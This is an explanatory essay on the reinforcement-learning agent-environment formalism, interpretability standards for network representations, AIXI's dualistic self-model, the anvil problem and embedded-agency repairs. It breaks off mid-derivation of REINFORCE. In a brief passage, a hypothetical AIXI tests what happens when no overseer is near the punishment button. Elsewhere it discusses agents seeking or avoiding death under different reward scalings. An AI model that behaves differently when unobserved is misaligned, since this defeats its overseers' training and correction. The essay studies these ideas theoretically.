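# The agent-environment formalism of reinforcement learning and what a trained network represents

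## What do agent, environment and reward mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used the method on board games, video games and robots. Its large-scale use on large language models began in 2022 with InstructGPT, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

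Textbooks describe all of these problems in the same way. An agent chooses actions, and an environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with new observations and rewards. This description is very useful, but it is easy to read too much into it. Whether a network trained under it must picture itself as outside its world, or must want the quantity labelled "reward", depends on what "agent", "environment" and "reward" refer to. The usual diagram of two boxes joined by arrows can suggest both conclusions, because it can look like a mind on one side and a world on the other.

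### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description, or formalism, is the Markov decision process (MDP). The standard version, as Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, sets it out, has six parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
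- a reward function $R(s, a)$, which fixes the reward for taking an action in a state and may involve chance;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution $d_0$ over starting states.

"Markov" means that the present state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. Its score is the expected return, the average over all the chance involved of the discounted sum of rewards:

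$$v^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a flat with a hall and a kitchen, and only the kitchen gets dirty. A state records where the robot is and whether the kitchen is dirty, so there are four states. The robot can move to the other room or vacuum. Moving always succeeds and earns a reward of −1 for the electricity used. Vacuuming a dirty kitchen cleans it with probability 0.8 and earns 10 if it does. Everything else earns 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

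At the first time step the robot is in the hall and the kitchen is dirty. The policy selects "move", the reward is −1, and in the next state the robot is in the dirty kitchen. At the second step the policy selects "vacuum", which gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, or 8 on average. If the episode ends there and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the expected return is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Staying in the hall returns 0, so the trip is better. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the expected return of the trip is −0.2, and the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, leaves the kitchen dirty. Which policy is optimal therefore depends on the rewards and discount factor that the designer chose.

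Real robots rarely observe the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the hidden state and gives the agent only an observation that depends on it. When the cleaning robot is in the hall, its camera shows only the hall, so it can't see whether the kitchen is dirty. If the kitchen is dirty on half of all mornings, going in to vacuum has an expected return of −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 2.6, and a robot that can remember yesterday's cleaning may do better. The policy therefore has to use the history of observations or a summary of it. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses separate symbols for the world's hidden state, the observation and the agent's internal state. The fully observed MDP is the special case in which all three coincide, and there Murphy uses one letter for both the world's state and the agent's internal state. The shared letter is a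 notational convenience and isn't evidence about what happens inside a robot.

Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports the conditions under which it holds: a reward function can express a set of preferences over outcomes only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, but some philosophers deny that justice and happiness, for example, can be compared. The result is about which goals a designer can write as a reward function, and it doesn't establish what goal, if any, a system has after training on one.

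### Where the boundary goes

The agent-environment boundary separates whatever chooses actions from whatever responds to them. In the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This puts the boundary further in than a robot's casing, where newcomers often assume it lies. The cleaning robot's policy can select "move", but the wheels may slip and the motor may stall, so the wheels and motor belong to the environment, along with the battery and the camera. In one of the book's examples, a robot that collects empty cans, the state consists only of the charge left in the battery, even though the battery is part of the robot's body.

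Sutton and Barto also treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens on a chip inside the machine, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could change it at will would have no task. They draw the boundary at the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so the agent may understand things beyond the boundary, including exactly how its rewards are computed.

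Other authors place the boundary between agent and environment differently. In Murphy's diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. Both books can describe the same physical robot correctly. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

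Jiang uses programs that learn to play Atari games to show how much it matters where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. These programs usually shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment, which then delivers small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. For many existing algorithms, once the engineer has fixed the class of functions the program can learn, the choice is purely subjective and the program behaves identically either way.

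Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change what theorists can prove about a program, however, even though the program stays the same. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner meets one of two situations with equal probability. Only one action is available, and its reward is 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If this inability is treated as part of the agent, the environment has two states and the learner's prediction is wrong in each. If it is treated as part of the environment, there is a single state with a random reward, and the learner predicts the average reward exactly. For the same learner on the same data, a standard style of performance guarantee gives a value of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second. The learner's actual value is 0.5 in both cases, since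 it has no other action to take.

Language models offer the same freedom, since one network can fit two descriptions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition as appending that token. The environment is therefore deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers models that issue commands to an outside system and read the replies. There, an action is a whole command, up to the marker that ends it. The environment's code executes the command, returns the next state and computes the reward.

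The boundary between agent and environment is a free choice, but it can affect what the network learns once engineers build it into software. The *Practitioner's Guide*, for example, excludes the environment's tokens from the quantity that training minimises, and counts only the model's own.

### What the word "agent" can name

In the formalism, "agent" names a role. None of the six parts of an MDP is an agent, and Abel and colleagues observe that the field has a canonical mathematical model of the environment but not of the agent. The models theorists do propose assume very little. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent as any function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns probabilities over actions. They define an environment as any function that takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities over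 observations. They point out that swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so the kitchen becomes the agent and the robot its environment. Calling something an agent in this sense therefore does not imply that it has thoughts, a body or a point of view.

"Agent" can also mean the policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws no real distinction between the two. A policy is a mathematical function that gives the probability of each action after each history. A printed table and a neural network can implement the same policy, so knowing the full policy is not enough to know how the network chooses its actions.

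The policy network is a neural network with a particular set of weights. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner distinguishes it from the policy. A network such as GPT-4 outputs scores for possible next tokens, and a sampling procedure uses those scores to choose one. The network and the procedure together determine the policy, so using the same weights with more random sampling produces a different policy. Commenters on the essay give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that chooses moves by combining a network with a search through possible continuations. This combination defines a different policy from the network alone.

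Lastly, "agent" can mean the network together with its training algorithm, which is the procedure that collects behaviour, computes rewards and changes the weights. This combination has a fair claim to the word, because it is the part that gets better at earning reward in an environment it did not know at the start. A network with frozen weights may have no such ability. But the combination also contains the code that computes the reward, which Sutton and Barto place in the environment. The boundary around what learns and the boundary in the formalism are therefore different boundaries. (One reader of Turner's essay would keep "agent" for something else again, the running system with its inputs and outputs connected.)

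Turner objects that calling a trained network an agent assumes it plans towards a goal, when researchers should be investigating whether it does. The label was already in use by 1995, before anyone could have examined a modern network. Another reader replies that reinforcement learning may still favour goal-like machinery, because its feedback is sparse and leaves the training process more room to find its own way to a distant target. Turner also leans towards thinking, with low confidence, that reinforcement learning ties existing abilities together into goal pursuit. They disagree about how strong this tendency is, and the use of the word "agent" is not evidence either way.

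The meaning of "the agent maximises reward" depends on what "agent" refers to. If the agent is an optimal policy, the sentence is true by definition. If it is the network together with its training algorithm, the sentence roughly describes what the two tend to do together. If it is the network alone, the sentence is an empirical claim about what the weights compute, and it could be false even of a network that scores very well.

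### Showing that a network represents something

Claims about what a network "pictures" or "believes" need a standard of evidence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers, sorts the existing uses of "representation" into three levels. At the weakest level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the next level, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or stored in a form that later processing could use. At the most demanding level, the system must use the information. Questions about a network's picture of itself or its world call for this last sense, in which a network represents something when it carries information about it in internal states that it uses to choose its outputs.

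Decoding is the easiest test to run. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its activations (the numbers its units produce) and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. If a probe can predict whether the kitchen is dirty from the cleaning robot's activations while it is in the hall, the information is present, but the robot's choices need not depend on it. The activations may hold remnants of earlier processing that no later step uses, a possibility that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises in its review of the method. The information a probe can extract also need not match what the rest of the network can extract. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complicated for that probe.

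*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a network can contain information it doesn't use, and can use information that a probe recovers poorly. Huang and Chang trained an image network to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it did with perfect accuracy. The network has a set of activations for each patch of the image, plus one that summarizes the whole image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes more than 90% of the time, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image to the same place in a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was identical in both images. The pattern held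 across 20 pairs of images. Someone relying only on probes would have misidentified the layers where the network counts.

This kind of swap is an intervention, and it provides evidence that decoding does not, but it also has limits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so the measured effect mixes the loss of that part with the response of the rest. Neuroscientists have found the same problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region stops the singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component is thought to perform, then checking for the specific changes this predicts.

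A state that represents something should also be able to misrepresent it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this one of three criteria, along with the state carrying the information and the network using it. Under this criterion, inserting the pattern for a property should make the network more likely to treat an input as having that property when it does not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies much the same criteria to neural networks. To test the cleaning robot, one would insert the pattern for "dirty kitchen" when the kitchen is clean. If the robot then drives in and vacuums the clean floor, it is acting as it would if the kitchen were dirty. This is much better evidence that the pattern represents a dirty kitchen than a successful probe would be.

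Researchers can also test whether a system uses information without intervening on its activations directly, by changing the evidence it receives and observing its behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs that hunt cardboard cut-outs as readily as worms, as long as the cut-outs share a worm's general shape and movement. This suggests that hunting relies only on features the two have in common. A similar test would give the cleaning robot a false dirt reading from a kitchen sensor. If the robot goes to the kitchen when the reading is "dirty" and stays in the hall when it is "clean", with everything else held fixed, its behaviour depends on something that tracks the state of the kitchen. Baker and colleagues caution that unnatural stimuli may set off mechanisms that ordinary ones do not. A behavioural test also cannot show where in the network the information is. But it works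 on systems whose activations nobody outside the developer can inspect, and it gives direct evidence about what the system does. A probe result is weak evidence on its own, but the case is strong when all these tests agree.

By these standards, the set of actions is usually a fact about the network as well as the formalism, because the output layer has to produce a score for each action. The discount factor is a number in the training code, and experiments are needed to find out whether anything in the network corresponds to it. The reward function and the boundary between agent and environment are harder cases. The two-box description is called Cartesian, or dualistic, because it treats the agent as separate from the world and connected to it only through fixed channels. An actual robot, or a computer running a language model, is a physical part of that world. The formalism settles what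 AIXI can believe, since AIXI is an idealised agent that consists of nothing but an equation. A neural network gets its contents from gradient updates, the small changes to its weights that a training algorithm computes from reward, so what it can believe remains an open question.

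## Why does the formalism settle what AIXI can believe about itself?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that could learn to act well in any environment a computer program can generate. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined decision theory, which identifies the best action when the probabilities of its outcomes are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives a way to predict a sequence whose source is unknown. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation covers every possible program, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal learning. One equation contains all of AIXI's reasoning, so it also determines what AIXI can believe about the world and itself.

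### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which together make up a percept $e_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of the rule as a single expression, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight $W$ to every possible sequence of percepts:

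$$W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second step uses these weights to choose an action:

$$\text{choose } a_k \text{ to maximise } \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are the actions and percepts from the first cycle to the last one, $m$, which the designer fixes in advance.

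- $q$ is a program, which serves as one hypothesis about the environment. Given a sequence of actions, it outputs a sequence of observations and rewards.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
- The condition under the sum in the first step keeps only the programs whose output matches every percept so far, along with the possible future under consideration.
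- $(r_k + \dots + r_m)$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last one.
- Each sum in the second step averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for a later cycle. They alternate because AIXI will see each percept before it has to choose the next action.

Suppose AIXI controls the cleaning robot for two mornings and can send it to either the kitchen or the hall each morning. Suppose also that only three programs exist, and that they predict these rewards:

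| Program | Length | Weight | First morning | Second morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | kitchen 1, hall 0 | kitchen 1, hall 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | kitchen 0, hall 1 | kitchen 0, hall 1 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | kitchen 1, hall 0 | kitchen 0, hall 3 |

Programs A, B and C have 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the total weight. If AIXI chooses as well as it can after the first morning, its expected total reward is 11/7 (about 1.57) if it starts with the kitchen and 8/7 (about 1.14) if it starts with the hall, so it chooses the kitchen. If the reward is 1, program B has made a false prediction and drops out, leaving A with 4/5 of the weight and C with 1/5. On the second morning the kitchen has an expected reward of 0.8 and the hall 0.6, so AIXI chooses the kitchen again.

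The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs over its whole lifetime. It needs no separate learning rule, since a program drops out of $W$ as soon as its output doesn't match what happens.

### What the hypotheses can contain

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the same beliefs as a mixture of environments, which may involve chance:

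$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\; \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the percept in cycle $t$, $h_{<t}$ is the history of actions and percepts before it, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives probabilities for the next percept, and the mixture $\xi$ averages these using the current weights, $w_\nu(h_{<t})$. Simpler hypotheses start with larger weights. Each new percept multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that percept, divided by the probability the mixture gave it. For example, a hypothesis doubles in weight if it gave the percept twice the probability the mixture did.

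The mixture $\xi$ contains all of AIXI's beliefs, so anything AIXI can believe, including about itself, must be expressible in some hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ or in the weights.

In both $W$ and $\xi$ the actions appear only to the right of the bar, as conditions, so every hypothesis takes an action as an input from outside and returns probabilities for percepts. A hypothesis can still describe AIXI's hardware in detail. For example, it can include a room with a robot that has a computer inside it, and predict that the camera image goes black if a hammer hits the computer. But it can't represent that this computer produces $a_t$, because the next action arrives from outside whatever happens to the computer in the description. The chain of "max" operations also assumes that AIXI will choose the best available action in every later cycle, and no event in any hypothesis can change this assumption.

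AIXI's hypotheses also exclude an exact copy of AIXI. A computer can run every hypothesis, or at least approximate it steadily from below. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than these hypotheses. AIXI could predict much of what another AIXI did, but it could never hold the exactly correct hypothesis about it.

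The formalism places the agent outside the environment, and AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is inside, so the inference from formalism to ontology is valid for AIXI. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm. AIXI could learn many facts about the robot that carries out its actions, but it cannot believe that its choices depend on that robot's hardware.

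However, AIXI can assign a probability to its percepts ending. Some programs run forever without producing another output, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death, because 0 is the lowest possible value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, the same agent seeks death.

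Surviving makes AIXI more confident that it is safe, even when it isn't. If two possible environments are identical except that the risky one ends the agent with probability 0.1 in each cycle, then each cycle AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one by 0.9. After 20 cycles the ratio is about 12% of what it was. Only dying would count as evidence for the risky hypothesis, and a dead agent can't update. This applies only to dangers AIXI has faced. If it never walks off a cliff, it may go on believing that walking off would kill it. So AIXI can represent an end to its experience, but not the damage to the machine doing its calculations that would cause that end in practice.

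### The anvil problem

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this gap would be fatal to AIXI and to AIXItl, a computable version with limits on program length and running time. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes his prediction that they would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The reasoning is that AIXI explores when some hypothesis predicts a high enough reward, and that none of its hypotheses allows an event in the world to alter AIXI's computation.

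Rob Bensinger developed the argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. The defender first proposes training. Engineers could lower the reward a little as AIXI lifts the anvil, and a learner this good at generalising would soon avoid dangerous things. Bensinger makes three objections:

- AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers recognise as dangerous, and would miss threats they don't notice.
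- Small punishments near the edge of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and an agent that values information might jump to find out.
- AIXI would notice that punishments come only when someone is near the button, and would have reason to test what happens when nobody is.

The defender then proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can expect its percepts to stop. Bensinger replies that a program which reproduces the past and then halts needs extra bits to encode the halt. A shorter program will always reproduce the same past and carry on, and AIXI has never seen a halt that would favour the longer one. The theorem by Martin and colleagues supports part of this argument, since survival shifts weight towards safe environments. But it also shows that AIXI may keep a high estimate of the risk from actions it has never tried, such as dropping an anvil on itself.

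Bensinger proposes giving agents "bridge hypotheses", uncertain beliefs about how their internal states correspond to physical things. AIXI has only one bridge, which identifies each percept with the output of a program, and no evidence can revise it. Bensinger concedes that his alternative is informal and might have worse flaws.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the same contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy plays real life. She is smaller than the world she has to model and is made of the same material as everything else in it. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, and she can examine and change her own parts. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like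 Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they use AIXI as their mathematical model of Alexei.

Adding the agent to its own model creates new problems, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that wants money should take the $10. But suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The probability of taking the $10 is then zero, so calculating the expected money given that it takes the $10 means dividing by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. It can prove "if I take the $10, I get $0", which is logically true because it never takes the $10, and then take the $5 because of that proof. AIXI avoids these problems by treating its action as an input that could have any value, so the same separation that keeps it from locating itself in the world also makes its options easy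 to compare.

### Whether AIXI would destroy itself

Hutter doesn't accept that AIXI would drop the anvil. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who has discussed the question with Hutter, says Hutter thinks dualism does little harm in practice, because most people in history believed in an immaterial soul and still mostly kept their bodies intact.

One reader objected that people had pain to protect them, whatever they believed about souls. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, and some lose limbs or die young. Wyeth replied that engineers can give AIXI an equivalent by connecting sensors that reduce the reward when the robot it controls is at risk. AIXI could learn to avoid these signals long before it understood them. Hutter's 2012 article describes a humanoid robot run by AIXI whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition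 of its body, and partly on a teacher. Hutter writes that without a teacher at the start, the robot would run out of battery. He leaves open whether AIXI could learn self-preservation or whether some of it would have to be innate.

Other critics of Bensinger deny that the problem has anything to do with self-models. They argue that any agent that learns by trial and error is in danger when a single mistake can be permanent. A toddler who has never encountered a cliff is at risk however good its idea of itself, so parents watch the toddler. This explains well why a first encounter with an anvil is dangerous. Bensinger replies that people also learn from the deaths of others, because they take themselves to be the same kind of thing, and that AIXI cannot make that inference about its own calculations.

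But AIXI may not need that inference to avoid anvils. It could watch anvils crush other robots and learn that crushed robots stop moving. It could then predict that its own commands would have no effect once its robot was crushed, and that its rewards would fall. Whether it would reach this conclusion in time depends on its experience and on how its designers set the rewards. AIXI's equation prevents it from regarding its calculation as a physical process, but it doesn't follow from this alone that AIXI will destroy itself. Wyeth (2025), announcing the paper with Hutter, reported finding no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent.

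### Recomputing past actions

Wyeth traces part of the disagreement with Hutter to a detail in AIXI's definition. The equation fixes what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but someone has to decide what it does after a history containing actions it would never have chosen. Such a history arises if, for example, engineers run a current through the robot's computer and the robot backs into a wall.

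The usual extension takes the recorded actions as given and chooses the best next one. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a foolish friend play a video game badly. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's choices. When tampering changes AIXI's actions, AIXI likewise treats the changed actions as inputs and learns nothing about what caused them. It can repeat this any number of times without ever suspecting that a larger shock, or an anvil, would corrupt its actions permanently.

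Wyeth's variant ignores the recorded actions and uses only the percepts so far to recalculate, from the first cycle onwards, what AIXI would have chosen. It then chooses its next action as if it had taken those actions. Suppose the recalculated action is "vacuum", but the camera shows the robot backing away, and this mismatch occurs only when the engineers apply the current. The simplest hypotheses that fit the percepts will then include a rule by which the current changes what the robot does. Once AIXI also knows some physics, it can infer that an anvil would permanently interfere with its actions.

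Wyeth proves a theorem that makes part of this exact. Take any environment, and any rule $f$ that changes the agent's chosen actions before they take effect. One can describe the tampering as something done to the agent, or build $f$ into the environment and leave the agent alone. The theorem states that Wyeth's variant, with its actions corrupted by $f$, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untouched AIXI in the environment that has $f$ built in. The two therefore have the same expected reward. As long as a computer could calculate $f$, the altered environment is one that AIXI has among its hypotheses, so the variant can learn about the tampering as it would learn any other regularity. (How trained policies respond when something modifies their actions depends on the training algorithm.)

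The variant still can't believe that its choices come from a brain. It learns how physical events corrupt its actions and avoids the harmful ones. Wyeth's argument that it would avoid the anvil is less formal than the theorem. Wyeth assumes that someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI, and that engineers tamper with it safely before giving it powerful limbs. A real approximation would make errors, though fewer with more computing power, and it might classify its earlier errors as corruption. Wyeth could not prove how that would turn out. The variant may also be unable to conclude that it is part of the universe just from seeing that computers exist.

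### Hypotheses that include the agent's own actions

A more direct repair is to let the hypotheses predict the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this version, which they call Joint AIXI. Its hypotheses describe a single process that generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and their weights become

$$w_i(h_{<t}\, a_t) = w_i\, \frac{\nu_i(h_{<t}\, a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}\, a_t)}$$

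where $\nu_i$ is one such hypothesis and $\xi_U$ is the mixture of them all. In ordinary AIXI the actions were only conditions, but here they are part of what each hypothesis has to predict. A hypothesis that expected AIXI's past actions gains weight, so what AIXI does becomes evidence about the world.

Researchers had usually assumed that this repair fails, without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on about the simplest environment possible, with two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward that always equals the action. Ordinary AIXI has no difficulty here. Suppose the rule that the reward copies the action starts with a weight of 0.001 in the mixture. The rule assigns probability 1 to every reward that occurs, so the probability the mixture assigns to the whole sequence of rewards can never fall below 0.001. This limits the mixture's total error, however long the sequence.

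Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. A hypothesis that captures the copying rule must also predict the actions, and it can lose weight to hypotheses that predict them better. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability Joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer program could generate the sequences that cause the failure. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence when it chooses its own actions, so the result doesn't show that it would behave badly in practice.

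A small change to the mixture, called normalisation, gives a positive result. As in ordinary AIXI, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation scales them so that they add up to 1, turning 0.6 and 0.2, for example, into 0.75 and 0.25. The probability Joint AIXI gives to the correct next percept then approaches 1 in every deterministic environment among its hypotheses that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open. One drawback is that normalisation removes the missing probability that represents death in the account by Martin and colleagues.

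Another repair is to include the true process among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard because an agent that reasons about every program is more powerful than any of them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program involving chance outputs 1 with more than a given probability. The program may itself consult the oracle, which can lead to paradox. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the paradox in this case by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

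With such an oracle, a reflective version of AIXI belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include agents like itself. An ordinary computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends that result to programs with any finite number of possible outputs. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

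*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that starts out uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from its past ones and looks only one step ahead for an improvement, whereas AIXI searches through every future plan. The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repaired the argument by having the agent occasionally act at random, and proved that it eventually comes close to optimal. Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

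*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes that separation as well. Each hypothesis in its framework is a "universe", which describes the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and the framework uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. The agent's predictions then converge on the truth even while other agents in that universe are learning too.

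An agent like this can use facts about itself as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of it play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world therefore betrays its copy. An embedded agent can reason that its copy will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the preference for short programs supports this reasoning, because a universe containing two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one containing two different agents. They also suggest their agents as a theoretical model for AI systems built on large pretrained networks, which likewise predict actions and percepts together. Their proofs are about the idealised agents, and the resemblance doesn't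 show that any particular network has beliefs about itself.

### What the equations specify

In all of these proposals, changing the equations changes what the agent believes. When Wyeth and Hutter make the agent predict its own actions instead of conditioning on them, they get a different agent, which learns different things from the same events. But for many of the Atari-playing programs that Jiang discusses, moving the boundary between agent and environment changes only how we describe the program.

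Hutter describes a working approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being told the rules. It combines an explicit method for weighting predictions with an explicit search through possible futures. As with AIXI, its design shows which environments it can consider, so the difference between AIXI and the Atari programs isn't that AIXI is an ideal and they are real.

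AIXI's equation describes its reasoning, and the agent consists entirely of the mixture and the maximisation in that equation. The equations used to train a network describe how training selects it. They don't restrict the finished network to a list of hypotheses, and it can score well without having any hypotheses of that kind. Two networks trained on the same Markov decision process could earn the same return while one represents the computer it runs on and the other doesn't.

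## What does training do to a network, and where does the reward go?

AIXI receives a reward in every percept and chooses its actions by adding up the rewards it expects. A typical policy network does neither. It takes an observation and computes a score for each action, and a separate training algorithm later uses the reward to change the network's weights. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described a family of such algorithms and named it REINFORCE. The reinforcement learning methods now most common for language models build on the same update.

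### The policy-gradient update

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the update from the expected return. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the network, and $\tau$ for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. If $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of that trajectory under the current weights and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward, the expected return is

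$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

To increase $J$, the algorithm needs its gradient, $\nabla_\theta J$, which gives the rate at which $J$ would rise as each weight increased. Nobody can sum over every possible trajectory, but calculus supplies a way round this. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, the gradient is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces:

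$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The algorithm can therefore estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the weights, so the others have a gradient of zero and disappear. REINFORCE runs an episode and then makes this change:

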